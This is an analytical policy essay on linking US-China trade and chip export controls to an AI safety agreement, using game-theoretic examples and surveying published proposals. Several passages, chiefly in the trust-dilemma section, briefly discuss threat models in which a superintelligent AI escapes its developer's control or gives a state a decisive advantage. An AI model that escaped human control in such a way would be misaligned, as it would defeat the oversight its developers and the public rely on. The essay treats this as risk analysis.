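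The same problem appears when chips are the reward in a repeated game. At a discount factor of 0.8, the AI agreement from the previous section fails on its own, because B gains 10 from a breach and loses only 8 in the future. If A adds tariff relief worth 1 a year, B's future loss rises to 12 and the agreement holds. If A instead adds chips worth 1 a year, and these raise B's gain from a breach to 15, the agreement fails because B's future loss is still only 12. The chips would have to be worth at least 1.75 a year for the agreement to hold.

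B's temptation to breach may also grow with each delivery. If each yearly delivery adds 1 to B's gain from breach, that gain reaches 12 after the second delivery and exceeds B's future loss after the third. A would foresee this and want to stop after the second. But if B expects deliveries to stop, it has less to lose by breaking the agreement, so the reward becomes less effective even before the last delivery arrives. Because chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, B's useful stock may level off before it makes breach worthwhile.

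A chip ban, unlike a tariff, can reduce B's gain from breach if B still needs new chips to finish the work that would break the agreement. Suppose that losing them would cut that gain from 10 to 7. The future loss of 8 would then be enough to deter B without any trade penalty. So the case for using chips depends heavily on whether a rival that wants to race can do so with the chips it already has.

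Sharing safety techniques raises the same question on a smaller scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Americans would probably want even adversaries to adopt a method that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. A shipment of advanced chips would probably have a less favourable ratio of safety gains to capability gains.

### Standards that hold themselves in place

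A shared technical standard needs less enforcement than a limit on AI, because a state that abandons it alone usually hurts itself. Suppose states A and B each have a test for dangerous abilities in AI models. If both use A's test, A gets a benefit of 4 a year and B gets 3, since A's companies have less to change. If both use B's test, these payoffs are reversed. If each uses its own, companies have to pass two tests, officials cannot compare the results, and each state gets 1.

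Once both states have adopted A's test, leaving would cut B's payoff from 3 to 1, a gain from breach of −2, so B would stay even if it cared nothing about the future. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The states still disagree about which test to adopt, which helps explain why governments compete to write standards that both sides will later want to keep.

Andrade similarly argues that AI developers cannot avoid an agreed method of measuring a model the way exporters can avoid a tariff by shipping goods through a third country. American and Chinese engineers already draft AI standards together in a joint committee of two international standards bodies, the ISO and the IEC.

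The standard is only partly self-enforcing, because it covers how to measure a model but not what a government does with the result. A government could apply the common test to every model it reports while secretly training another. Governments would still be tempted to cheat on a training limit, even if they all agreed on how to measure it.

A standard that nobody wants to leave is also hard to use as a penalty. If A abandoned the common test to punish B for racing, A's own payoff would drop from 4 to 1. A could more plausibly stop accepting B's test results, so that B's companies had to repeat the tests before selling in A's market. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, sees approving standards for accepting foreign assessments as one possible area of cooperation. Joint safety evaluations would also need common tests.

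China has created an organisation that could help it spread its preferred standards. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which would help countries align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, according to Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 and eight more joined soon afterwards, but no major Western democracy is a member.

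WAICO mostly offers practical help to developing countries. Its priorities are training and research, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the United Nations, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 training opportunities over five years. China could withhold such benefits from members, but not from the United States, which receives none.

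WAICO's influence on an AI agreement would therefore be indirect. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance* suggests that norms and standards might spread more through infrastructure and Chinese models than through documents. If enough countries adopted these standards, American companies would have a commercial reason to meet them too. WAICO can also grant observer status to non-members, which Graylin and colleagues recommend as a less demanding form of engagement than membership. The United States could become an observer as a small concession, which it could later withdraw.

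### Proposals to connect chips, trade and safety

*Chips for Peace* comes closest to using chips to enforce an AI agreement. O'Keefe models the proposed agreement loosely on the nuclear non-proliferation system. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep dangerous capabilities from non-members through export controls and other means. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut off its access to advanced chips and models.

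O'Keefe recognises that a state might break the agreement and keep the computing power or model weights it had received. Some of the benefits he lists would be easier to withdraw than others. A member could lose subsidised access to a hosted model overnight but would keep any chips in its own data centres. He also concedes that the plan would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and remained outside. Chips for Peace is designed around the United States and its allies, so it would enforce restraint between Washington and Beijing only if China joined.

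Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations is more interested in a direct agreement with China. He supported the chip controls in 2023, but argued in The New York Times in April 2026 that they had failed and that the two countries should align on AI safety. He told The Wire China that he would not give up the controls unilaterally, but would consider loosening them as a "sweetener" if that secured an agreement under which both governments reviewed models before release and restricted open weights. In his view, the United States would not be giving up much, because the controls had left China only about six months behind.

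His colleague Chris McGuire, a former White House official, disagrees and, by Mallaby's account, expects the shortage of chips to hurt China more as AI systems need more computing power. The warnings from Chinese companies in November 2026 give this view some support. Both views raise a problem for the exchange. If the controls barely slow China, Beijing may not offer much restraint to have them lifted. If they slow it a great deal, Beijing might offer more, but lifting them would also speed up the race more. The exchange looks best if Chinese companies want the chips mainly for ordinary commercial services and the agreement can limit the chips to that use.

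Other proposals connect trade and AI more loosely. A 2025 article in the South China Morning Post argued that a temporary tariff reduction showed the United States and China could cooperate, and urged Xi and President Donald Trump to use the opening to negotiate an AI safety treaty. The treaty would restrict development only when models came close to posing global threats. Both countries would govern computing power on equal terms, replacing Washington's unilateral controls. The article did not propose withdrawing the tariff cuts if either side broke the treaty, so trade would help start the negotiations but not enforce the treaty.

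Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, think Trump's transactional style could produce an "AI deal", partly because they believe export controls can only delay powerful Chinese AI. They expect the two countries to verify their commitments by tracking computing power. Their argument, like that of the *South China Morning Post* article, relies mainly on a shared interest in avoiding disaster. They warn that the trade war will make negotiations difficult.

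### Export controls and safety as one subject

Many Chinese participants in the debate see export controls and AI safety as already linked, not as separate matters that the two governments might choose to link. In a July 2026 speech, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control and also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports a warning from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. Thorbecke herself opposes trading chip access for safety promises.

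In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University (2026) asks only that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, since technical cooperation depends on a minimum of political confidence. The request would tie the timing of new controls to the talks without requiring Washington to lift existing ones.

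Several people at Chinese AI companies made a stronger argument to Graylin and colleagues. They said the United States would increase their access to computing power if it cared about safety, because developers short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing. If this is true, chips and safety are linked in substance, and easing export controls would make AI safer directly as well as winning Chinese cooperation.

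The evidence for it is thin. The same conversations suggested that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of following government rules and give safety research little priority. Thorbecke cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release over the past year. More chips would make further testing possible, but companies that compete on performance might well use them for training instead. An agreement could reserve some of the computing power for tests, provided that inspectors could check how the companies used it.

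### The argument that commercial ties weaken leverage

Andrade draws the opposite lesson from commercial ties. In the China Focus essay, he argues that a decade of tariffs and export controls failed to discipline American companies in China because the two economies were already too entangled. Companies rerouted their supply chains to avoid the restrictions, and China could retaliate. He thinks governments still have a chance to control AI because perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries do the most advanced work, and most have close ties to the state. He wants the two governments to agree on AI directly, starting with an incident hotline and common tests, before sales abroad and open-weight models make the field as hard to control as trade.

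Andrade's evidence counts against tariffs as a penalty, since rerouted trade reduces what the target loses, but it is weaker evidence against linkage in general. The policies he describes were one-sided attempts to pull companies out of China and hold back its technology. Entanglement made those attempts expensive for the United States, but it also gives both countries something to lose if cooperation ends, which is what a repeated game requires. Andrade uses the same reasoning when he argues that mutual vulnerability would make an incident hotline self-enforcing.

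The demand must also be small enough to accept, and this condition is harder to meet. Andrade argues that economic pain will not make a state give up an interest it regards as existential, and he thinks China saw permanent American dominance in advanced technology as an existential threat. A mutual limit on dangerous AI would require less of China than accepting that dominance, because it would bind both countries. But if either government believed its survival depended on reaching advanced AI first, it might accept losing chips, minerals and trade together.

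## The case against: an AI prize too large for trade to outweigh

In the example so far, trade could enforce restraint on AI partly because the two issues were of similar size. A state gained 10 by breaching the AI agreement and 3 by breaching the trade agreement, and trade had a slack of 13 to cover an AI shortfall of 2. Many people who expect very powerful AI think the stakes in AI are far larger relative to trade. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being left behind permanently, and that any arms control agreement would therefore be extremely unstable. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, quotes the passage to dispute it. But if Aschenbrenner is right about the prize, a government might give up a great deal of trade to win it.

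### Scaling up the AI stakes

Suppose the discount factor stays at 0.8 but everything at stake in the AI agreement is multiplied by k. A state that breaches the agreement now gains 10k and later loses 8k, so the shortfall is 2k. The stakes in trade are unchanged, so the slack of 13 from trade covers the shortfall only if k is at most 6.5.

| k | Gain from breaching both | Future loss | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
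| **1** | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| **5** | 53 | 56 | 3 |
| **6.5** | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| **10** | 103 | 96 | −7 |

When k is 10, a state gains 103 by breaching both agreements and loses 96, so it breaches both. The trade agreement would have held on its own with 13 to spare, but because it is linked to the AI agreement, it falls too. Each state then loses 4 a year that it would have kept if the two governments had not linked trade to AI.

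Large AI stakes outweigh trade only because the AI agreement would fail without linkage. If δ were 0.85, the future loss from an AI breach would be about 11.3k, more than the gain of 10k, and raising the stakes would widen that margin. At a δ of 0.8, the future loss is a fifth smaller than the gain, so the shortfall grows with k while trade's contribution stays fixed. The minimum δ needed to sustain the linked agreements therefore rises from 0.68 when k is 1 to 0.81 when k is 10, close to the 0.83 that the AI agreement needs by itself.

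A government usually knows its own stakes better than its rival's. Two governments might link the agreements believing that k is 5 for both, and later find that it is 10 for one of them. Linking could still be reasonable. If the link holds at a k of 5, it preserves AI cooperation worth 10 a year to each state, and if it fails, each loses trade worth 4 a year. On these figures, linking is better on average than not linking if the chance of success is above about 29 per cent. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a collapse in trade, just as an AI race begins, would make war more likely.

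Trade's slack may shrink as the rivalry grows. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can cooperate on disputed issues by limiting their military competition, but the temptation to go to war restricts how far they can do so. Because arming to deter an attack is expensive, it makes the status quo less valuable to the state that pays for it, which creates a feedback loop. Competition over AI might similarly make trade less valuable. If new controls and suspicion reduced the yearly value of trade cooperation from 4 to 3, its slack would fall from 13 to 9.

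### A prize that comes once

In the scaled example, the two states can still punish each other over AI after a breach. Suppose instead that AI offers a single prize, worth G to the state that breaks the agreement, and that afterwards there is no AI cooperation left to withdraw. A state that breaches both agreements gains G + 3 and loses only trade, worth 16. It will keep the agreements only if G is 13 or less.

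More patient governments can resist a larger prize. At a δ of 0.95, a recurring loss counts as 19 times its yearly size, so losing trade counts as 76 and the limit on G rises to 73. Someone who expects the winner to dominate world politics permanently may still put G above that limit.

The post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) explains why the temptation might not fade with time. Overfishing depletes a sea, so cheating becomes less rewarding, and the countries meet again the next season. An AI lead, by contrast, does not run down with use and may grow. The post also points out that claims about the prize can drive the race even if they are false, because governments act on what they believe. Likewise, G in the condition above is the prize a government expects, which may be far larger than the one it would get.

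### A winner that escapes punishment

The limit of 13 assumes that the loser can still withdraw trade and that losing it would still hurt the winner. Steven Miller, a political scientist, objects to models that give states the same choices in every round. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), he argues that once one side can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A winner in AI might escape punishment without eliminating the loser, if the loser were too frightened to cut off trade or if the winner's AI could replace what the loser used to supply.

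Let q be the probability that the winner escapes. The expected loss of trade is then 16(1 − q), and restraint holds only if

**G ≤ 16(1 − q) − 3**

The limit is 9 at a q of 0.25 and 5 at a q of 0.5. When q is above about 0.81, cooperation fails however small the prize is, because a state could gain 3 by cheating on trade and expect to lose less than 3. It would breach both agreements even if AI gave it nothing but the chance of escape. At a δ of 0.95, the limit at a q of 0.5 is 35, so patience still helps, but it cannot make up for near-certain escape.

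These figures only illustrate the logic. Nobody knows G or q for the United States or China, and q may be especially hard to judge. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the first state to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage only if two conditions held. The AI would have to increase the state's military capability very rapidly, since rivals could keep up with a gradual increase or interfere in time. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares people speculating about whether ASI could undermine deterrence to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

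### When survival is at stake

Katzke and Futerman want to prevent a race to ASI, but they make a blunt argument against relying on linkage. A commitment device changes a player's payoffs so that it will keep its word. A public promise is a weak example, which works because breaking it damages the state's credibility. Higher stakes require a stronger device, and they conclude that no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs when survival is at stake. A threat to end trade would face the same difficulty.

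In their example, the United States is about to develop ASI and believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it and a 10 per cent chance of losing control, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will develop ASI, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that puts its own survival first regards loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad. It therefore chooses to develop ASI despite the danger to humanity, because developing it carries a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20 per cent chance.

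Giving survival a value, S, connects the example to the trade figures. Developing ASI raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, so G is 0.1 × S. With no chance of escape, the trade link restrains the United States only if S is 130 or less, about eight times the 16 it would lose in future trade. The link doesn't restrain a government that values survival above any amount of trade.

Linkage might still help by lowering the chance that China would develop ASI. If fear of losing trade cut that chance from 20 per cent to 8, holding back would become the safer choice for the United States. But for trade to have that effect, China would have to value its survival less, relative to trade, than the United States does, or see less danger in holding back. If both governments reason as the United States does in the example, neither can count on trade to restrain the other.

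Katzke and Futerman also set a higher standard than linkage has to meet. They want a commitment that would make cooperation the best choice even if the other side defected. Under a trigger strategy, cooperation has to be best only while the other side also cooperates. This lower standard is easier to meet, but still too hard if breaking the agreement would greatly raise a state's chance of survival.

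### The race as a trust dilemma

The example of the 10 and 20 per cent risks leaves out most of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman go on to describe. They argue that anyone who thinks ASI is decisive enough to race for should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous.

A rival that sees another state approaching a decisive advantage has reason to attack that state's data centres first. If the rival seemed unlikely to attack because it expected to win, the race would be too close for anyone to have time for safety. An ASI able to overpower the world's strongest militaries would also threaten its own developer if it escaped control, and the rapid progress that makes it decisive would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled ASI would give a few people a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, including its democratic institutions. In the example,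 the American choice would reverse if war alone added more than 10 percentage points of equally disastrous risk.

They therefore model the race as a trust dilemma, with these payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

(Their own table gives the same numbers, but it matches their argument only if readers take the column player's payoff first.)

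If A expects B to hold back, A does better by holding back too (10) than by racing (2). If A expects B to race, A does better by racing (1) than by holding back (0). Neither state needs a penalty to keep an agreement, only enough confidence that the other is keeping it. They argue that verification can supply that confidence. It doesn't change the payoffs, but it makes a breach visible, and a state that knows a breach will lead to a mutual race has no reason to commit one. They add that the danger of war over ASI may be enough to enforce the agreement.

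Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. With their payoffs, A should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that B will do so. This low threshold depends on the payoff for holding back alone, which is 0, only 1 less than in a mutual race, even though the rival may end up with complete military dominance. If that outcome is worth −50 instead, A has to be at least 86 per cent sure of B. So the fear of falling behind that makes a trade penalty too weak also means that verification has to be much more reliable.

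### If only one side sees the danger

The race is a trust dilemma only for a government that thinks racing alone would be worse than joint restraint. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) assign each state a payoff of 5 if neither races, but only 3 to a state that races alone, because even the winner faces serious risks. They consider cooperation "far from unrealistic" if the leading nations come to understand those risks.

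In the model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a state that races alone either wins or loses control of its AI. Racing alone becomes worse than joint restraint once the chance of losing control exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. If they are equally large, it is 50 per cent. The post cites Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. But these are company leaders' estimates, and the post's author is unsure what to make of Xi's mention of loss of control in a recent speech.

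One government that doubts the danger is enough to start a race. In the earlier example from Abraham and colleagues' model, suppose A expects a loss of 25 from catastrophe and B expects only 10. A would keep an agreement if it trusted B. But B would get 70 by accelerating alone and only 60 from joint restraint, so it accelerates. A expects this and accelerates too, because it would get 35 in a joint race but only 15 by restraining alone. Both would have preferred joint restraint to this outcome. Verification would not prevent the race, because it would only confirm that B is accelerating, which A already expects.

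Linkage could help here. B gains 10 by breaking the agreement, which is less than the 13 of trade slack if the two invented examples use the same scale. In general, the gain from breach in this race is 20 minus the expected loss from catastrophe. Without linkage, restraint requires each government to put that loss at 20 or more. With the trade link, 7 is enough, though the figure rises to 15 if a breaching state has an even chance of escaping punishment. Trade therefore has to outweigh only what remains of the AI prize after the expected loss from catastrophe is subtracted.

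Agreeing about the danger may not be enough when one state is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose whether to pause or to race to superintelligence, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both consider catastrophe bad enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they consider it less bad, the game can become a trust dilemma or an unavoidable race, and the temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. For other parameter values, it is rational for the frontrunner to pause while the laggard races, hoping to overtake its more careful rival.

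Roussel and colleagues think the world is becoming more worried about uncontrolled AI. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Letters and polls are weaker evidence of what a president or a party leadership would do in secret than of public concern. Roussel and colleagues also say the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

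### Why danger may not stop a race already under way

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even two governments that fully understand the danger may race. Each has to decide when to deploy AGI in a race that has already begun. A catastrophe would hurt both, whoever caused it, but each expects the other to deploy if it waits.

Suppose the first deployment brings a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses 1,000, and the winner of the race gets 50. A state that deploys first expects 50 − 100 = −50. If it waits, its rival deploys, and it expects −100. It therefore deploys, although it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. If the loss would be 10,000 instead, the state expects −950 from deploying first and −1,000 from waiting, so it is still better off by 50 if it goes first. The expected harm is the same in both cases, so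 it doesn't affect the choice. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss, and finds that this region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. He also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, because the winner would still take everything.

His result differs from Abraham and colleagues' because they model states that have not yet begun to race and can still choose restraint together. In the example, each state would get 0 if neither deployed, which is better than −50. The way out Katzke and Futerman propose therefore depends on when states act as well as on whether they share a view of the danger.

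A trade penalty can cancel out for the same reason. If trade will end whichever state deploys first, a state that is certain its rival will deploy expects to lose trade anyway, so the threat gives it no reason to wait. The penalty deters such a state only if it falls more heavily on whichever state deploys first. Tan proposes liability that only the deploying player would pay. Between states, the nearest equivalent might be sanctions by third countries that keep trading with the state that held back.

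### Relative gains

A state may also reject a deal because its rival would gain more, even if that means giving up a large gain of its own. Without central enforcement, a state's security depends on how its capabilities compare with those of others. Joseph Grieco made this argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), a defence of realism, the school of thought that explains international politics mainly by states' search for security and power. He thought that theorists of cooperation such as Axelrod and Keohane had overlooked it.

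Grieco expressed this idea as a formula in which a state's utility is its own gain minus a sensitivity, s, multiplied by the difference between its rival's gain and its own. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, tests the formula on a deal that gives one state 25 and its partner 60. At an s of 0.7, the first state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts, although Grieco's verbal argument implied that it should refuse. It would refuse at an s of 0.72. Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally benefits more. By the same logic, a state that feared an AI race enough might accept an agreement that favoured its rival.

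This sensitivity is a problem for linkage because it affects AI and trade differently. Suppose a state gains 10 by breaching the AI agreement and its rival loses 10. With an s of 1, the breach is worth 10 + 20 = 30 to the state that commits it, far above the limit of 13. A trade war in which both states lose 4 a year leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the penalty carries no extra weight. It carries less weight if the rival would lose more, so a state that would lose 4 a year while its rival lost 6 would count the loss as only 2.

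Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, replies that states need not care about relative gains for their own sake. In his model, how much they care depends on the constraints they face. Miller concludes that this concern should be explained rather than assumed, and that the explanation lies in the security environment, including how easy it is to attack. Two nuclear powers that cannot safely attack each other have less reason to worry about which of them gains more from soybean trade.

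That reply helps the case for linking ordinary trade issues, but it helps less with AI. If advanced AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent, a gap between the two states now could decide whether one can defend itself later, so by Powell's reasoning both governments would watch the gap closely. Their concern would grow with q, the chance that a winner escapes punishment. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, an exchange with Powell and Duncan Snidal, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

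Snidal's own work is less favourable to linkage between only two states. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* finds that relative gains impede cooperation between two players, but matter much less as the number of players grows or if the game was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. Washington and Beijing are therefore close to the worst case for cooperation, unless both already regard the race as a trust dilemma.

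### Making the prize smaller

Supporters of linkage can try to reduce the prize rather than match it with an equally large penalty. An agreement would then depend less on punishment. Scott Barrett thinks environmental treaties work when their terms give each state its own reasons to join and comply, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies that standard to a pause in AI development.

Sharing the benefits of AI is one way to do this. In the race described earlier, first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and B expects a loss from catastrophe of 10. If the winner had to pass 20 to the loser, the two places would be worth 80 and 40. Accelerating alone would then be worth 60 to B, the same as joint restraint, so B would gain nothing by a breach. Tan similarly finds that sharing enough of the prize closes the suicide region. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when the winner's advantage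 is smaller, a smaller loss from catastrophe is enough to make a pause stable.

But a winner that can escape punishment can also refuse to share. If the winner had an even chance of keeping everything, accelerating alone would be worth 65 to B, compared with 60 for joint restraint, and half the original temptation would remain. Sharing is more believable if it happens before either state has a decisive lead. A state could give its rival access to each new model as it appeared, although that would also help the rival in the race.

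Governments can also reduce the head start a breach provides. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on AI chips with built-in means of enforcing an agreement, looks for the type of agreement that least increases the first defector's chance of winning. Suppose that, in the same race with no sharing, accelerating alone gives B a 60 per cent chance of coming first instead of 75 per cent. The advantage from accelerating falls from 20 to 8, which is less than the expected loss of 10, so B prefers joint restraint. Dividing the race into smaller steps might have a similar effect, if no single step offered much of the prize.

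Finally, governments can link only part of their relationship to AI, which limits the damage if the AI agreement fails but also weakens the threat. Suppose the trade agreement has two parts. A state gains 0.5 by breaching the first part and then loses 2.5 a year, so its slack at a δ of 0.8 is 9.5. It gains 2.5 by breaching the second part and then loses 1.5 a year, so its slack there is 3.5. Linking only the first part to AI can deter a breach for a one-time prize of up to 9.5. If the AI agreement fails, each state loses 2.5 a year and keeps the 1.5 a year from the second part.

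The first part provides almost three-quarters of the enforcement power while putting less than two-thirds of the trade benefits at risk. Governments could look for issues like this, where they would gain little by cheating and lose a lot if cooperation broke down. But if the prize were 11, the partial link would be too weak to sustain cooperation, and only the full link would work. The governments would then have to risk the whole trade agreement, shrink the prize further, or leave trade out of the AI agreement.

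## The case for keeping safety talks apart from chips and trade

The gains from leading in AI may be too large for trade to outweigh, so the United States and China could keep trade, including chips, out of their talks on AI safety. Several American analysts recommend this, but they disagree about what Washington should do outside the talks. Some want experts from both countries to exchange safety methods while chip policy is decided separately. Others want the same narrow talks, but also want Washington to tighten its chip controls as far as it can, to give China more reason to negotiate seriously.

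### Measures each side wants anyway

A government that fears an AI-assisted epidemic has reason to test its models for that danger whether or not its rival does. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) starts from this point and proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country takes safety measures because it thinks its own security requires them, and experts from the two countries meet to compare threats and methods. Americans have worked longer on testing the most advanced models. Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system that requires developers to register and test their models.

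Sheehan doesn't expect either side to trust the other. If Chinese officials say they are testing for some danger, the Americans cannot take their word for it, but a detailed conversation often makes clear whether the officials have thought hard about the danger. Without such contact, he expects each government to assume the other is racing ahead with no safeguards.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, adopt his idea and propose an agenda. Specialists would discuss AI-assisted hacking, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would not discuss export controls, Chinese access to American models or any pressure on China to restrict its open-weight models. The talks would turn to red lines or limits on release only after a long period of building confidence.

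In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) says Washington should reject any deal that trades chips for safety, but he thinks a technical exchange has better prospects than it had in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab has since developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. Singer would still limit the exchange, letting experts discuss how to organise a red team (a group that tries to make a model misbehave) but not the particular prompts that draw out sensitive data.

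The weakness of parallel action is that a state acting alone ignores the benefit to its rival. Consider two possible measures, with invented yearly values:

| | Cost | Benefit to the state that acts | Benefit to its rival | Result if it acts alone | Result for each if both act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing models for help with biological weapons** | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Delaying powerful models until tests are complete** | 5 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

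Both states will test even without an agreement. Neither will delay its release, although each would gain 2 if both did, because a state that delays alone loses 2 and a state that releases on time while its rival delays gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described much the same problem in September 2026, when he said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress quotes his remark in its call for talks about pacing AI development.

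However, exchanging methods can change these figures. If the two countries' testers found a way to finish sooner that cut what each state loses by delaying from 5 to 2, each would delay even if the other did not. Better evidence of the danger would have the same effect if it raised a state's own benefit from 3 to 6. Parallel action is therefore more useful where governments neglect safety because they know too little about it than where they fear losing the race. Sheehan accepts that his approach might not be enough, and treats binding agreements as a bonus.

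Governments sometimes take similar measures without a bargain. In July 2026 MacCarthy reported in Tech Policy Press that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting access to approved users, as the United States had begun to do. But each government acted partly because it feared that the other would use such models to attack its networks. That fear can lead both countries to control access while they continue to race.

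### Paying a rival to be safe

Sheehan also doubts that one government can get another to work on safety by offering something in return. The problem changes as models improve, so progress depends on people who want to solve it, and he thinks a half-hearted concession "simply won't work". If Chinese officials want to talk about safety only to get chips, he says, the Americans should walk away. Washington would also have trouble judging whether China had kept its side of such a deal, because it could count the tests Chinese developers ran but could not easily tell how hard the testers had looked for problems.

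Offering a reward for safety measures can even reduce safety, because it gives a government a reason to withhold measures that it would otherwise take. In the table above, testing is worth 3 a year to a state that acts alone, so at a discount factor of 0.8, starting now is worth 15 in total. Suppose China hears that Washington might give it a one-time supply of chips worth 10 in return for a promise to test. If China waits a year and then starts testing whether or not it gets the chips, it can expect 0.8 × (15 + 10p), where p is the chance of getting them. Waiting is better for China if p is above 37.5 per cent. Chinese models then go untested for a year, which hurts the United States as well.

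A supporter of linkage could reply that Washington should offer concessions only for measures that Beijing would not take on its own, such as the delay in the table. In principle this removes the problem, since Beijing loses nothing by waiting for a concession without which it would not act. But Washington would have to guess what Beijing would do without concessions, and Beijing would have good reason to seem reluctant.

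### When another quarrel closes the channel

Talks on one subject can also end because of a dispute about something else. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures. According to a translation by the China Aerospace Studies Institute (2022), China cancelled three sets of military contacts and suspended climate talks, along with cooperation on migrants, criminal cases, transnational crime and drugs.

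China's suspension of the climate talks had little to do with the climate. A senior climate expert explained that the visit had damaged political trust, "a fundamental premise of any cooperation" between the two countries (Hou, 2022, *China suspends climate talks with US*). John Kerry, the American climate envoy, called the decision "disappointing", according to China Daily. A few days later, a Chinese spokesperson replied that the United States should bear the consequences (Xinhua, 2022, *US must bear consequences of climate talks suspension*). The two governments agreed to resume the talks that November.

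The damage can be large even if such interruptions are rare. Suppose safety talks are worth 2 a year to each state and, when kept apart from other disputes, have a 5 per cent chance of ending in any year. At a discount factor of 0.8, they are worth about 8.3 in total. If ties to trade and Taiwan raise that chance to 25 per cent, the total falls to 5, and the threat of losing the talks deters less.

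But the climate talks are an awkward example for advocates of separation. Washington hadn't offered China anything in return for them, and Beijing still suspended them as a penalty. One government can't keep a channel separate just by declaring it so. An exchange of technical information may be especially vulnerable, since a government can suspend it to show anger while giving up little. After the first official AI talks, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) concluded that the two countries could not fully separate discussion of AI from the rest of their relationship.

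More recent experience is a little more encouraging. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and American politicians pushed for tighter chip controls. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, expected the presidents to meet and discuss AI the following week despite this, and they did. But the trade and AI discussions are barely separate. The same officials lead both, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that they have held both in the same round of talks.

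### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

President Joe Biden's administration had already tried to hold AI talks with China about safety alone. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the talks near San Francisco in November 2023, along with two other deals on military contacts and fentanyl, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*.

The two governments described the agenda differently before the meeting. American officials told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on technical risks and expected no joint statement. They added that American "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", as Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* reported. China's foreign ministry listed technological risks, global governance and, in a phrase that left room for chips, "other issues of respective concern", according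 to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

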